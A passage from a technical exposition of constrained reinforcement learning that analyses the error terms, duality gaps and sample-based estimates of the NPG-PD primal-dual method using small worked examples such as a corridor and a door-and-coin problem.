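Any method that solves a regression problem, including one that works from samples, can compute this step without building or inverting F(θ). Since A_L = A_r + λA_g, one can also fit the reward and utility advantages separately and combine the results as w = w_r + λw_g.

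With one parameter per state-action pair, the fit is exact and the step is the multiplicative weights update of the tabular case. For a log-linear policy, the score function is φ(s, a) minus the policy's average feature vector in state s, so the fit has only d unknowns. The score function of a neural softmax policy has the same form, with the gradient of the network's output in place of φ(s, a), so the regression features change after every update.

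For log-linear policies, Ding and colleagues analyse a variant that fits the state-action values Q with the original features φ. Agarwal and colleagues call it Q-NPG and note that it coincides with the natural gradient when the compatible error is zero, because adding the same amount to every action's logit in a state does not change a softmax policy. When the fit is imperfect, the two can differ. A fit to Q also has to match the overall level of value in each state, which does not affect the choice of action.

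### Which states the errors refer to

Suppose a corridor leads to a room. In the corridor, action 1 has an advantage of 0.5 and action 2 has an advantage of −0.5. In the room, these are reversed. The current policy chooses each action half the time. Reaching the room takes several correct moves in a row, so this policy spends 1% of its time there, while the optimal policy spends half. The policy class has a single parameter, whose feature is +1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2 in every state.

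The least-squares fit minimizes 0.99 (0.5 − w)² + 0.01 (0.5 + w)², which gives w = 0.49 and a mean squared error of only about 0.01 on the current policy's data. But the step makes action 1 more likely everywhere, including in the room, where it is the wrong action. On the optimal policy's states and actions, the same fit has a mean squared error of 0.49. The fitted advantage of the optimal policy's actions is 0.49 in the corridor and −0.49 in the room. It therefore averages 0, while the true advantage averages 0.5, and to first order the step brings the policy no closer to the optimal one.

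Ding and colleagues therefore adopt an error decomposition from Agarwal and colleagues that uses several distributions over state-action pairs. Training episodes start from a distribution ν₀, which the user chooses to cover many state-action pairs, and then follow the current policy. The resulting discounted visit frequencies at step t are ν^(t). The same frequencies for the optimal policy, starting from the original distribution ρ, are ν*.

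The **transfer error** ε_bias is an upper bound on the mean squared error under ν* of the exact least-squares solution under ν^(t), the solution that unlimited data would give. For general smooth policies, ν* is the distribution of the optimal policy's states and actions, and the target of the fit is the advantage. For log-linear policies, ν* pairs the optimal policy's states with uniformly random actions, and the target is Q. In the corridor example, ε_bias is 0.49, and a second parameter that applies only in the room would reduce it to 0.

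The **estimation error** ε_est accounts for the difference between the exact solution and the w computed from finite data. It is an upper bound on the extra mean squared error this difference causes under ν^(t), the distribution that supplies the data. More trajectories reduce it.

A small extra error under ν^(t) can still be a large one under ν*, if the optimal policy relies on features that the training data rarely contain. The **relative condition number** κ limits this. For log-linear policies it is

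κ = max over w of E_{ν*}[ (w · φ(s, a))² ] / E_{ν₀}[ (w · φ(s, a))² ].

For general smooth policies the score function replaces φ. The ratio then depends on the current policy, and κ bounds its expected value.

With one parameter in the corridor example, κ is 1 because the squared feature is 1 everywhere. Adding the second parameter raises κ to 50 when ν₀ puts 1% of its weight on the room. The richer class removes the transfer error, but there is little data for learning the new parameter. Starting half of the training episodes in the room would bring κ back to 1.

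κ is never larger than the largest ratio of ν* to ν₀ and can be much smaller. Agarwal and colleagues point out that some starting distribution always makes κ of order d, the number of features, however many states there are. It depends only on the features, so finding it does not require knowing the optimal policy.

### From on-policy error to transfer error

The error a user sees during training is the on-policy one, the mean squared error under ν^(t). Write ε_approx for an upper bound on what remains of it with unlimited data. If ν* gives no state-action pair more than c times the weight that ν^(t) gives it, the transfer error is at most c · ε_approx. Every training episode starts from ν₀, and the first step carries a share 1−γ of the discounted weight, so ν^(t) is at least (1−γ)ν₀ everywhere. Therefore

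transfer error ≤ ‖ν*/ν₀‖_∞ / (1−γ) · ε_approx,

where ‖ν*/ν₀‖_∞ is the largest ratio between the two distributions. In the corridor example, ν* gives the room 50 times the weight that ν^(t) does, and the transfer error is 49.5 times the on-policy error, so the first step of this argument can be nearly tight.

In the earlier grid world example, with a uniform ν₀ and uniform actions in ν*, the largest ratio is again at least 10.5, so the factor is at least 105 at γ = 0.9. If ν* instead uses the optimal policy's actions, and that policy always takes the same action in the state where it spends half its time, the factor is 420. With an on-policy error of 0.01, the bound then guarantees only that the transfer error is below 4.2.

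Ding and colleagues also state their log-linear theorem with ε_approx in place of ε_bias. This version is never tighter, because it replaces the transfer error with an upper bound on that error. It can be much looser when the features describe the optimal policy's states well but the current policy rarely visits those states.

If Q is exactly linear in the features for every policy, ε_approx is zero and so is the transfer error, provided ν₀ covers ν*. Agarwal and colleagues give linear MDPs as an example. In a constrained problem, the Q-functions for both reward and utility must be linear in this way.

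### The two theorems

Both theorems of Ding and colleagues use step sizes η₁ = η₂ = 1/√T and keep the multiplier in the same interval as in the tabular case. Both also assume that the fitted vectors w_r and w_g have length at most W. The guarantees hold in expectation over the sampling.

For log-linear policies with feature vectors of length at most B,

average optimality gap ≤ C₃ / ((1−γ)⁵ √T) + (2 + 4/ξ)/(1−γ)² · [ √(|A| ε_bias) + √( κ |A| ε_est/(1−γ) ) ],

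average constraint violation ≤ C₄ / ((1−γ)⁴ √T) + (4 + 2ξ)/(1−γ) · [ √(|A| ε_bias) + √( κ |A| ε_est/(1−γ) ) ],

with C₃ = 1 + log|A| + 5B²W²/ξ and C₄ = (1 + log|A| + B²W²)ξ + (2 + 4B²W²)/ξ.

For general smooth policies, let β be the bound on how fast the gradient of log π_θ(a | s) changes with θ. Then

average optimality gap ≤ C₃ / ((1−γ)⁵ √T) + (1 + 2/ξ)/(1−γ)² · [ √ε_bias + √( κ ε_est/(1−γ) ) ],

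average constraint violation ≤ C₄ / ((1−γ)⁴ √T) + (2 + ξ)/(1−γ) · [ √ε_bias + √( κ ε_est/(1−γ) ) ],

where β replaces B² in both constants.

The printed constant C₃ is too small when the slack ξ is small, because it has 1/ξ where the last step of the proof has a term with 1/ξ². The two versions agree at ξ = 1, but at ξ = 0.1 the proof gives a smoothness contribution of 401βW², while the printed constant includes only 50βW².

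The first terms have the same 1/√T rate as in the tabular theorem but far larger constants. Suppose the features have length at most 1 and γ = 0.9. Representing a value of 10 then requires W = 10. With ξ = 1 and four actions, C₃ is about 502, and reducing the first term of the gap to 1 takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ updates, compared with 490,000 under the tabular theorem.

The bound can also depend on the size of the problem through W. A tabular policy is a log-linear policy with one indicator feature per state-action pair, so w is the whole table of values. For the grid world with 84 pairs, W can be as large as 10√84, or about 92, which raises the count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The log-linear theorem therefore does not reproduce the dimension-free tabular result, even when both error terms are zero.

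### Where the proof changes

The tabular proof starts from an exact identity: the change in an action's log-probability equals η₁A_L/(1−γ) minus a normalizing term. For other policies Ding and colleagues replace this identity with an inequality that follows from smoothness,

log π_new(a | s) − log π(a | s) ≥ η₁/(1−γ) · w · ∇_θ log π(a | s) − (β/2) · (η₁/(1−γ))² ‖w‖².

The linear term takes the place of the advantage, and the quadratic term allows for the curvature of log π.

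Now average both sides over the states and actions of the optimal policy. The left side becomes KL(π*‖π^(t)) − KL(π*‖π^(t+1)), the reduction in divergence from the optimal policy. On the right, replacing the fitted advantage with the true one costs at most err_r + λ^(t) err_g, where

err_r = | E_{ν*}[ A_r(s, a) − w_r · ∇_θ log π(a | s) ] |

and err_g is the same quantity for utility. (For this step ν* contains the optimal policy's own actions in both theorems.) The performance difference lemma converts the average true advantage into a difference in values, which gives

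(V_r* − V_r^(t)) + λ^(t) (V_g* − V_g^(t)) ≤ (1/η₁) E_{s∼d*}[ KL(π*‖π^(t)) − KL(π*‖π^(t+1)) ] + (err_r + λ^(t) err_g)/(1−γ) + βη₁‖w‖²/(2(1−γ)²).

Ding and colleagues work with a looser version that has an extra factor 1/(1−γ) in the KL and curvature terms.

If the initial policy is uniform, as a log-linear policy is at θ = 0, the KL terms telescope as before when averaged over T steps and leave at most log|A|/(η₁T). For a general policy class, θ = 0 might not give a uniform policy, and the initial KL divergence then replaces log|A|.

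The curvature term does not telescope, unlike the corresponding log Z terms in the tabular proof. Those telescoped because every step improved the reward plus λ^(t) times the utility from any starting distribution. A step based on an imperfect fit can lower this sum in states where the fit is poor, as it does in the room. The proof therefore keeps the curvature term small by setting the step size η₁ to 1/√T instead of the constant 2 log|A|. Agarwal and colleagues find the same slowdown without any constraint. Their rate drops from 1/T for tabular policies to 1/√T for restricted policy classes, and they suspect that a faster rate requires tighter control of the errors at each step.

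The constraint makes the curvature term much larger. The combined vector is w = w_r + λw_g, so ‖w‖² can grow like λ²W². Since λ can be as large as 2/((1−γ)ξ), this multiplies the term by a factor on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ξ²).

To bound err_r, the proof splits w_r into the exact least-squares solution and the deviation from it. For general smooth policies, the exact solution contributes at most √ε_bias, because an average error is never larger than the root mean squared error. In the corridor example, the average error is 0.5 and the root mean squared error is 0.7, so the bound is somewhat loose. The gap can be much larger when errors of opposite sign cancel.

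The deviation contributes √(κε_est/(1−γ)) to the bound. The squared deviation under ν* is at most κ times that under ν₀. Since ν^(t) ≥ (1−γ)ν₀, the squared deviation under ν₀ is at most 1/(1−γ) times that under ν^(t). By a standard property of least squares, the squared deviation under ν^(t) is at most the extra regression error, which is at most ε_est.

For log-linear policies, the bound has two more factors. An advantage is Q(s, a) minus its average over the policy's actions, so an error in Q enters twice and doubles the coefficients. In each of these two terms, the actions come from the optimal or the current policy, but the theorem's error is defined under uniformly random actions. Either policy's probability of choosing an action is at most |A| times the uniform probability, which gives the factor |A| under the root.

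The rest of the proof is the same as in the tabular case, including the step that averages occupancy measures to control the constraint violation. The comparison policy π* is the best of all policies, whether or not the class contains it, and strong duality for the unrestricted problem is enough. The parametrization gap, the loss in the dual optimum from restricting the policies, therefore does not appear as a separate term.

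### How small the transfer error has to be

For a general smooth policy class with γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the error term is 300√ε_bias in the optimality gap and 30√ε_bias in the constraint violation. This assumes perfect estimation (ε_est = 0) and enough updates that the first terms vanish.

| ε_bias | Typical error in the advantage (root mean square) | Error term in the gap | Error term in the violation |
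|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.0011 | 0.033 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.000011 | 0.0033 | 1 | 0.1 |

No value exceeds 10 at this discount factor, so no policy can have a gap above 10. The theorem's bound is above 10 when ε_bias = 0.01, so it gives no information about reward, even though a typical error of 0.1 is only 1% of the range of values. Lowering the bound to 1, a tenth of that range, requires an ε_bias of about 0.000011, or a typical error of 0.0033.

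The violation bound is less demanding. With a slack of 1, the threshold is at most 9, so the violation cannot exceed 9 and a bound with an error term of 3 is still informative. But this term is three times the slack, so training against a stricter threshold may not be able to offset it. Tightening by 3 could leave the problem with no solution, because no policy is guaranteed to exceed the original threshold by that much. Tightening by 0.5 leaves a slack of 0.5, and the violation term becomes 25√ε_bias. The stricter threshold covers this term only if ε_bias, now measured on the states that the tightened problem's optimal policy visits, is at most 0.0004.

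Some of the 30 comes from rounding. The proof gives coefficients of 1/(1−γ) for the reward error and 2/((1−γ)²ξ) for the utility error, which are 10 and 200 here, but the theorem merges them into a single, larger coefficient of 300. Without the rounding, the terms at ε_bias = 0.01 are 21 for the gap and 2.1 for the violation. The rounding matters more when the slack is large. With ξ = 5, the gap term is 14 with rounding and 5 without, so only the unrounded version is informative.

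Most of what remains comes from the multiplier. The proof weights the utility error by the current multiplier λ^(t), then replaces λ^(t) with its upper limit of 20 in the last simplification. In a run where the multiplier never rises above 1, typical errors of 0.1 in both advantages contribute at most (0.1 + 0.1)/(1−γ) = 2 to the gap. To keep the contribution to 1, ε_bias can then be as large as 0.0025, more than 200 times the value in the table. A user who records the multipliers can therefore compute a much tighter bound after training than the theorem gives beforehand.

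The constraint increases the transfer term in the bound. For log-linear policies without a constraint, the transfer term in Agarwal and colleagues' result is 2√(|A|ε_bias)/(1−γ), which is 4 for four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε_bias = 0.01. With the same values and ξ = 1, the corresponding term in the log-linear theorem for constrained problems is 120. It is larger by a factor of (1 + 2/ξ)/(1−γ), here 30, because the multiplier could magnify every error in the utility fit.

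A longer horizon makes the requirement far stricter. At γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, values run up to 100, and limiting the gap term to 10 requires an ε_bias of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The typical error must then be about three millionths of the range of values, compared with about three ten-thousandths at γ = 0.9.

The estimation error has the same coefficient and is also multiplied by κ/(1−γ). With κ = 10 and γ = 0.9, an ε_est of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ adds 1 to the gap.

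These figures show that an error that looks small in a regression plot can still be too large for the theorem to guarantee a good policy. They come from upper bounds, so they don't show that NPG-PD performs badly when ε_bias is 0.01. The average error can be much smaller than its root mean square, and the multiplier can stay far below its limit.

### The 2020 version

The original version of the analysis, which Ding and colleagues published in 2020, fits the combined advantage A_L directly and assumes that the on-policy error of this fit stays below ε_approx at every step. Its bounds for general smooth policies are

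average optimality gap ≤ C₁ / ((1−γ)³ √T) + √( ε_approx ‖ν*/ν₀‖_∞ / (1−γ)³ ),

average constraint violation ≤ C₂ / ((1−γ)² T^{1/4}) + ( 4 ε_approx ‖ν*/ν₀‖_∞ / (T (1−γ)³) )^{1/4},

with C₁ = 1 + log|A| + βW² and C₂ = √(3 + 2λ* + 2 log|A| + βW²). The comparison policy is the best feasible policy within the class.

In the 2020 analysis, the violation shrinks only like T^{−1/4}, the rate of plain gradient steps in the tabular case. This analysis has no upper limit on the multiplier. Since the multiplier accumulates past violations, the average violation is at most λ^(T)/(η₂T). The proof shows only that λ^(T) grows no faster than T^{1/4}, and with η₂ = 1/√T this gives T^{1/4}/√T = T^{−1/4}. The later proof uses the optimal policy of the unrestricted problem as its comparison point. Strong duality holds for that problem, so the proof can use the stronger argument from the tabular case.

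The older bounds look better in other respects, because they contain lower powers of 1/(1−γ) and the approximation error in the violation vanishes as T grows. For the grid world with a ratio of 42 and γ = 0.9, their gap term is about 20 when ε_approx = 0.01. The later theorem gives 615, or 430 without rounding, for the largest transfer error consistent with on-policy errors of 0.01 for reward and utility.

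But the two assumptions are not comparable. The combined advantage is A_r + λA_g, so its error grows with the multiplier. If the reward and utility fits each have a typical error of 0.1 and the multiplier is 20, the combined error can reach 0.1 + 20 · 0.1 = 2.1. Then ε_approx is 2.1² = 4.41, and the older gap term is also 430. The multiplier affects the older bound through ε_approx and W, whereas it appears explicitly in the newer one. This dependence also casts doubt on the vanishing error term in the violation, because if the multiplier grew like T^{1/4}, keeping ε_approx fixed would require increasingly accurate fits to the utility advantage.

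Ding and colleagues say that the compatible error is often hard to control in modern machine learning and that the split into estimation and transfer error is a more practical description. The transfer error is not easy to verify in a real task either.

### Can anyone check the transfer error?

ε_bias is defined using the states and actions of the optimal policy π*, which training is supposed to find. In a problem small enough to solve with the linear program, one can test the theory by computing π* and then the error of every fit along a training run.

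For larger problems, one option is to bound the transfer error through the on-policy error. The user knows ν₀, and no probability exceeds 1, so the largest ratio of ν* to ν₀ is at most 1 divided by the smallest probability in ν₀. In the grid world with 84 state-action pairs, this bound is 84, and the factor at γ = 0.9 is 840. Guaranteeing an error term of 1 for a general smooth policy then requires an on-policy error of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. With very many states, the factor is too large for the method to be useful.

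A more promising option is to compare against a policy one already has. Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for an arbitrary comparison policy, and most of the constrained proof allows the same. Let π̃ be a known policy that meets the constraint, such as a hand-written controller. The gap bound then holds with the reward of π̃ in place of the optimal reward V_r*. The transfer error now refers to states that the user can visit by running π̃, so data can at least help assess the assumption about that error. The violation bound grows by (1−γ)ξ times the amount by which the reward of π̃ falls short of V_r*, because the last step of its proof relies on the optimal reward. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, a controller that earns 2 less than the optimum adds 0.2 to the violation bound.

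Even then, the accuracy required makes measurement difficult. Advantages can be observed only through noisy returns, so the squared difference between a return and the fit includes the variance of the noise. With a simulator that can restart from the same state and action, one can draw two independent advantage estimates, subtract the fitted value from each and multiply the results. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error. If each advantage estimate has a variance of 1, a standard error of 0.000011 requires about 8 billion pairs. A standard error of 0.0025, which is sufficient when the multiplier stays below 1, requires 160,000.

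The theorems also assume that the bound on the transfer error holds at every iterate. The policy, its advantages and the training distribution all change during the run, so a good fit at the start is no evidence of a good fit later. In the corridor example, a policy that learns to avoid the room soon collects almost no data from it, apart from what the starting distribution ν₀ provides. However, the proof uses only the average error over all steps, so a few bad fits in a long run do little harm, and checking the error regularly during the run would give a reasonable estimate of that average.

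Reward and utility need separate checks, and utility deserves more effort. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the coefficients are 10 for error in the reward advantage and 200 for error in the utility advantage, so a utility error adds 20 times as much to the bound as an equal reward error. The bound can therefore be vacuous even with an excellent reward fit if the utility fit is mediocre.

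## Strong duality when the policy class is restricted

The function-approximation theorems compare the trained policies with the best policy in the unrestricted class, where strong duality holds. Strong duality can fail in a restricted class. The multiplier may then converge to the value that minimizes the dual function even though no feasible policy in the class achieves the dual optimum.

### Where the gap comes from

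Each policy corresponds to a point with its utility value on the horizontal axis and its reward value on the vertical axis. The points for all policies form a convex region because both values are linear in the occupancy measure. A restricted class covers only part of this region, and that part can have dents or consist of isolated points.

The dual function of a class with parameters θ is

D_θ(λ) = max over θ of [ V_r + λ (V_g − b) ].

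For a fixed λ, the bracket is linear in the two values, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set of points as over all their weighted averages. Adding every mixture of the class's policies therefore leaves D_θ unchanged. Its minimum over λ, D_θ*, is the best reward value that mixtures can reach while meeting the threshold, provided some mixture strictly exceeds the threshold. If P_θ is the best reward value of a single feasible policy in the class, the duality gap D_θ* − P_θ is the amount by which allowing mixtures would raise the best feasible reward value.

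In the earlier example of the door and the coin, with γ = 0.9, opening the door and picking up the coin gives a reward of 0.9 and a utility of 0.9, while staying outside gives a reward of 0 and a utility of 1. If the class consists of these two deterministic policies and the threshold is 0.95, only staying outside is feasible, so P_θ = 0. The dual function is the larger of 0.9 − 0.05λ and 0.05λ. Its minimum is 0.45, at λ = 9, so the duality gap is 0.45. Mixing the two occupancy measures equally, by opening the door half the time and then always taking the coin, gives a reward of 0.45 and meets the threshold exactly, which closes the gap.

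Allowing stochastic policies does not by itself remove the problem. For example, a one-parameter log-linear class can assign the same probability p to opening the door and to picking up the coin. The utility is then 1 − p + 0.9p² and the reward is 0.9p². To meet the threshold, p must be at most about 0.052, so the best feasible reward is about 0.0025. For every λ the Lagrangian is convex in p, so it is largest at p = 0 or p = 1. The dual function is therefore the same as before, and the gap is still almost 0.45.

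*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that problems with several agents can have a duality gap even when each agent may use any policy, and that the gap persists after parametrization. Suppose two agents each pick 1 or 2. If both pick 1 they earn a reward of 1, if both pick 2 they earn a utility of 1, and otherwise they earn nothing. If the expected utility must be at least 0.5, the agents can achieve an expected reward of at most 0.086 by choosing independently, compared with 0.5 by sharing a coin flip.

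### The parametrization gap theorem

In the door example the restriction costs the dual optimum nothing: it is 0.45 for all policies and for both small classes. The parametrization gap, V_r* − D_θ*, is therefore zero, while the duality gap inside the class is large. Paternain and colleagues bound the parametrization gap. They call a class ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a policy π_θ with

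Σ_a |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s.

For rewards and utilities between 0 and 1, their argument gives

V_r* ≥ D_θ* ≥ V_r* − (1 + λ_c) c, with c = ε/(1−γ)²,

where λ_c is the optimal multiplier over all policies when the threshold is b + c instead of b.

The upper bound holds because a maximum over fewer policies cannot be larger. For the lower bound, fix λ and take the best policy for the Lagrangian among all policies. Some policy in the class is within ε of it in every state. Let x be the total absolute difference between their occupancy measures. Choosing actions differently contributes at most ε to x, and differences from earlier steps carry over with a factor of γ, so x ≤ ε + γx and x ≤ ε/(1−γ). Dividing by 1−γ converts occupancy measures into values, so the reward and utility values of the two policies differ by at most c each. Hence

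D_θ(λ) ≥ D(λ) − (1 + λ) c.

The term λc has the same effect on the dual function as raising the threshold by c, so the right side is the stricter problem's dual function minus c. Minimizing over λ and applying strong duality for the problem over all policies gives D_θ* ≥ v(c) − c, where v(c) is the best reward under the stricter threshold. Since v is concave, v(c) ≥ V_r* − λ_c c, which completes the proof.

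The published theorem has ε/(1−γ) where this version has ε/(1−γ)². One step of the published proof omits the factor 1/(1−γ) relating occupancy measures to values, which makes the bound too small for discounted sums. Suppose an agent on a ledge earns 1 per step until it steps off, and every policy in the class steps off with probability at least 0.001 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the best of all policies earns 100 and the best in the class earns 91, a loss of 9. Here ε is 0.002, so if the constraint never binds, the published bound allows a loss of at most 0.2 and the corrected bound allows up to 20.

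The constant also depends on the slack. The stricter problem has slack ξ − c, so λ_c is at most 1/((1−γ)(ξ − c)). With γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and ε = 0.001, c is 0.1 and the bound on the parametrization gap is about 1.2, where values reach 10. For two actions, this ε means that every action probability is within 0.0005 of its target. At γ = 0.99, the same ε gives c = 10, which exceeds ξ, so the theorem gives no bound. A finite bound would require ε below 0.0001.

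### What closeness in every state asks of a network

Because ε is defined by the worst state, a network that matches the target policy everywhere except in one rarely visited state can still have ε = 2, the largest possible value. Continuous state spaces make this worse. If a policy turns left on one side of a line and right on the other, a network whose probabilities vary continuously with the state must take intermediate values near the line, so ε is at least 1.

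A weaker condition is enough for the proof, which uses the distance between the policies only on average over the states that the unrestricted Lagrangian maximizer visits. A network that blurs a sharp boundary loses little if the maximizer seldom visits states near that boundary. The weaker condition has to hold at the multiplier that minimizes D_θ, which the user does not know in advance, so in practice it should hold over a range of multipliers.

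Some architectures fail for a different reason. Paternain and colleagues point out that most networks in the literature output only the mean, or the mean and variance, of an action distribution. A policy parameterized this way cannot imitate one that steers sharply left or sharply right with equal probability, however large the network is.

Their experiment varies the resolution of a tabular softmax policy instead. An agent crosses a grid world by one of two bridges, and the constraint is to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Grouping neighbouring states so that they share one action distribution increases the duality gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent fails to learn a successful policy. The increase is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment does not test the theorem's constant.

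A small ε also limits the duality gap inside the class. If we replace the best policy for the threshold b + c with the nearest policy in the class, the new policy has utility at least b and reward at least v(c) − c, so P_θ is also within (1 + λ_c)c of V_r*. The one-parameter door class has ε = 1, which is too large for this argument to give a useful bound.

### How NPG-PD avoids duality in the class

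Ding and colleagues quote the parametrization gap theorem with an unspecified constant, but their convergence proof doesn't use it. The proof compares with π*, the best of all policies, so anything that prevents the class from following π* enters through the transfer error.

The one-parameter door class illustrates this accounting. When NPG-PD starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0, with exact natural gradients computed on the current policy's states and actions, p soon passes 0.56. Above that level the natural gradient raises p for every value of the multiplier, so the run settles near p = 1 and permanently misses the threshold by 0.05. At large multipliers p = 0 would maximize the Lagrangian, but the updates never reach it.

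Near p = 1, staying outside has a utility advantage of 0.1, but the least-squares fit estimates it as about −0.42 because the same parameter is also used to fit the positive effect of picking up the coin on utility. The optimal policy stays outside half the time, so this error counts in the bound. Since the first step has a discounted weight of 0.1, the error makes err_g about 0.026, and the term 2 err_g/(1−γ) in the proof's violation bound is about 0.52. The bound is valid but loose, at ten times the actual violation. The proof therefore covers both the missing policies and the local maximum, although neither appears in it explicitly.

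The bound on the constraint violation relies on another policy that may lie outside the class, built from the averaged occupancy measures of all the iterates. If half the iterates had p = 0 and half had p = 1, this policy would be the equal mixture from the two-policy example, which no value of p produces.

This is harmless in the proof, which only needs the policy to exist, but a user who wants to deploy the policy cannot load it into the original network. The closest policy in the one-parameter class, measured by worst-state distance, has p = 0.75. Its utility is 0.756, which is well below the threshold and below the utility of either policy in the mixture. Training a larger network to imitate the averaged policy might work better, but the guarantee does not cover the imitation error.

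### Feasibility within the class

The Slater condition in these theorems can be satisfied by any policy, including one outside the restricted class. In the door example, staying outside satisfies it with slack 0.05. A rule that forces some exploration might restrict the one-parameter class to 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.9. The highest utility in the class would then be 0.909, so no policy in the class, or mixture of them, would meet the threshold of 0.95. The dual function would decrease without limit as λ grows, and an uncapped multiplier would keep rising.

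Paternain and colleagues note that their theorem technically still holds when an ε-universal class contains no feasible policy. The stricter problem over all policies is then infeasible too, so λ_c is infinite and the lower bound is minus infinity. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), which reuses the theorem for constraints on risk, assumes that the parametrized problem is feasible.

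If the full policy class contains a Slater policy, a sufficiently rich restricted class also contains a strictly feasible policy. The Slater policy's neighbour in the restricted class has slack at least ξ − c, which is positive if ε is below ξ(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, this condition is again that ε is below 0.0001.

Ding and colleagues place the class's optimal multiplier between 0 and 2/((1−γ)ξ) by applying the bound derived for the set of all policies. That derivation evaluates the Lagrangian at the Slater policy, so for a restricted class it would need a Slater policy in the class. In the restricted door class, no optimal multiplier exists. The convergence theorem is unaffected because it uses only the multiplier of the unrestricted problem. But for an infeasible class, the theorem's error terms cannot all vanish, because every iterate falls short of the threshold by at least a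 fixed amount.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, observe that one can verify feasibility over all policies by maximizing utility alone. For a network, if training on utility alone finds a policy with slack, the class is feasible and the measured slack is a valid ξ. If it finds none, the class may still be feasible, because the optimizer may have stopped at a poor local maximum.

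### Recovering a policy from the multiplier

Even when a policy class has no duality gap, turning a good multiplier into a good policy is still a problem. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) calls this primal recovery and describes it as a fundamental limitation of duality. Most recent progress has been in supervised learning, where a model minimizes a prediction loss subject to limits on other losses, such as measures of unfairness.

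Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, bound the constraint violation of every model that minimizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. They compare these models with the solution φ* over a convex set of functions that the class approximates to within ν. Their distance is an average over inputs, so it is much less demanding than closeness in every state. The squared difference between the model's constraint values and those of φ* is at most

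2βMν (1 + ‖λ‖₁) (1 + √(β/μ))²,

where M bounds how fast the losses change, ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers, and β and μ are the largest and smallest curvature of the unrestricted dual function between the two optimal multipliers. With the other constants fixed, reducing ν by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the constraint error by a factor of 10. For a multiplier that is only nearly optimal, the bound gains two terms, one for the step size and one for the error in minimizing the Lagrangian.

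In their experiment, a two-layer network predicts criminal reoffending under constraints that its output barely change with gender or race. After the accuracy had settled, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations. Even so, the final model had similar accuracy and constraint satisfaction to a predictor that draws a model at random from the training run for each prediction. Giving the network richer inputs reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

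The theorem does not carry over directly to constrained MDPs, because it requires a strongly convex objective and reward is linear in the occupancy measure. Strong convexity makes the Lagrangian minimizer over all functions unique. In the door problem with all policies allowed, by contrast, every policy that always takes the coin maximizes the Lagrangian at λ = 9, and one of them misses the threshold by 0.05. The approximation error ν is zero there, so a direct analogue of the bound would wrongly imply that no violation is possible. An entropy bonus makes the maximizer unique and the dual function smooth, so a version for regularized problems seems plausible, but β would probably grow as the bonus shrinks.

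Without such curvature, the results are weaker. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) proves a guarantee for an average over the iterates. It notes that recovering a feasible, near-optimal model can be difficult, although single gradient steps produced feasible models in its experiments. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) explains that, for nonconvex losses, the slope of the dual function determines only an average of the constraint values of several near-minimizers. In the two-policy door class at λ = 9, that average is exactly 0.95, but neither policy has a utility of 0.95.

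*AL-CoLe* (2025) instead changes the Lagrangian by adding a quadratic penalty for violations. In its supervised setting and under its assumptions, the solution of the constrained problem on the training data minimizes this augmented Lagrangian, and that solution violates the true constraint by at most the sampling error. In the two-policy door class, a penalty of more than 360 times the squared shortfall makes staying outside the better choice even at λ = 0, because the penalty for opening the door then exceeds its reward of 0.9. This closes the duality gap, but the value is 0, the most that a single feasible policy in the class can earn. Reaching 0.45 still requires randomizing between the two policies or enlarging the class.

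## Sampled gradients and sample complexity

The theorems so far either use exact values or put all the sampling error into one number, ε_est. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate values by running its policy, and every estimate requires steps in the environment. For general smooth policies, Ding and colleagues give a count of 1/ε⁴ trajectories for NPG-PD, which depends on a condition on the Fisher matrix. Later methods need only about 1/ε² samples, mainly because their proofs separate random noise in the policy step from systematic error.

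### Rollouts that stop at random

A value is an infinite discounted sum, but a rollout has to end somewhere. Sample-based NPG-PD stops each rollout with probability 1−γ after every step. The rollout reaches step t with probability γ^t, so the plain, undiscounted sum of its rewards has expected value

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ] = V_r.

Stopping each rollout at a random time accounts for the discount factor and keeps the estimate unbiased. Stopping every rollout at a fixed length would leave out the later terms of the sum. Rollouts average 1/(1−γ) steps, or 10 at γ = 0.9.

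The same device draws state-action pairs from the training distribution ν^(t). The agent starts from a pair drawn from ν₀, follows the current policy, and accepts the pair it has reached with probability 1−γ at each step. One rollout from the accepted pair (s, a) gives an estimate of Q(s, a), and a second rollout from s with a fresh action gives an estimate of V(s). Their difference Â is an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Each rollout records both reward and utility, so the same rollouts give estimates for both. At γ = 0.9, one advantage estimate takes about 30 steps, with 10 to find the pair and 10 for each rollout.

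The second rollout requires a simulator that can return to state s, which a physical robot usually cannot do. The variant for log-linear policies avoids this because it fits Q instead of the advantage, so the agent can continue from the accepted state-action pair. Training still has to start from ν₀.

These estimates are very noisy. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, so the true advantage is always 0. The sum of rewards along a rollout equals its length, which at γ = 0.9 has mean 10 and standard deviation 9.5. The advantage estimate is the difference of two such lengths, so its standard deviation is 13.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would require averaging over 18,000 pairs of rollouts.

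### Fitting the direction

NPG-PD does not average the estimates pair by pair. It feeds them into the regression that defines the natural gradient and solves that regression by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small step after every sample. For a sampled pair (s, a), the step is

w ← Proj[ w − 2α_k ( w · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) − Â ) ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) ],

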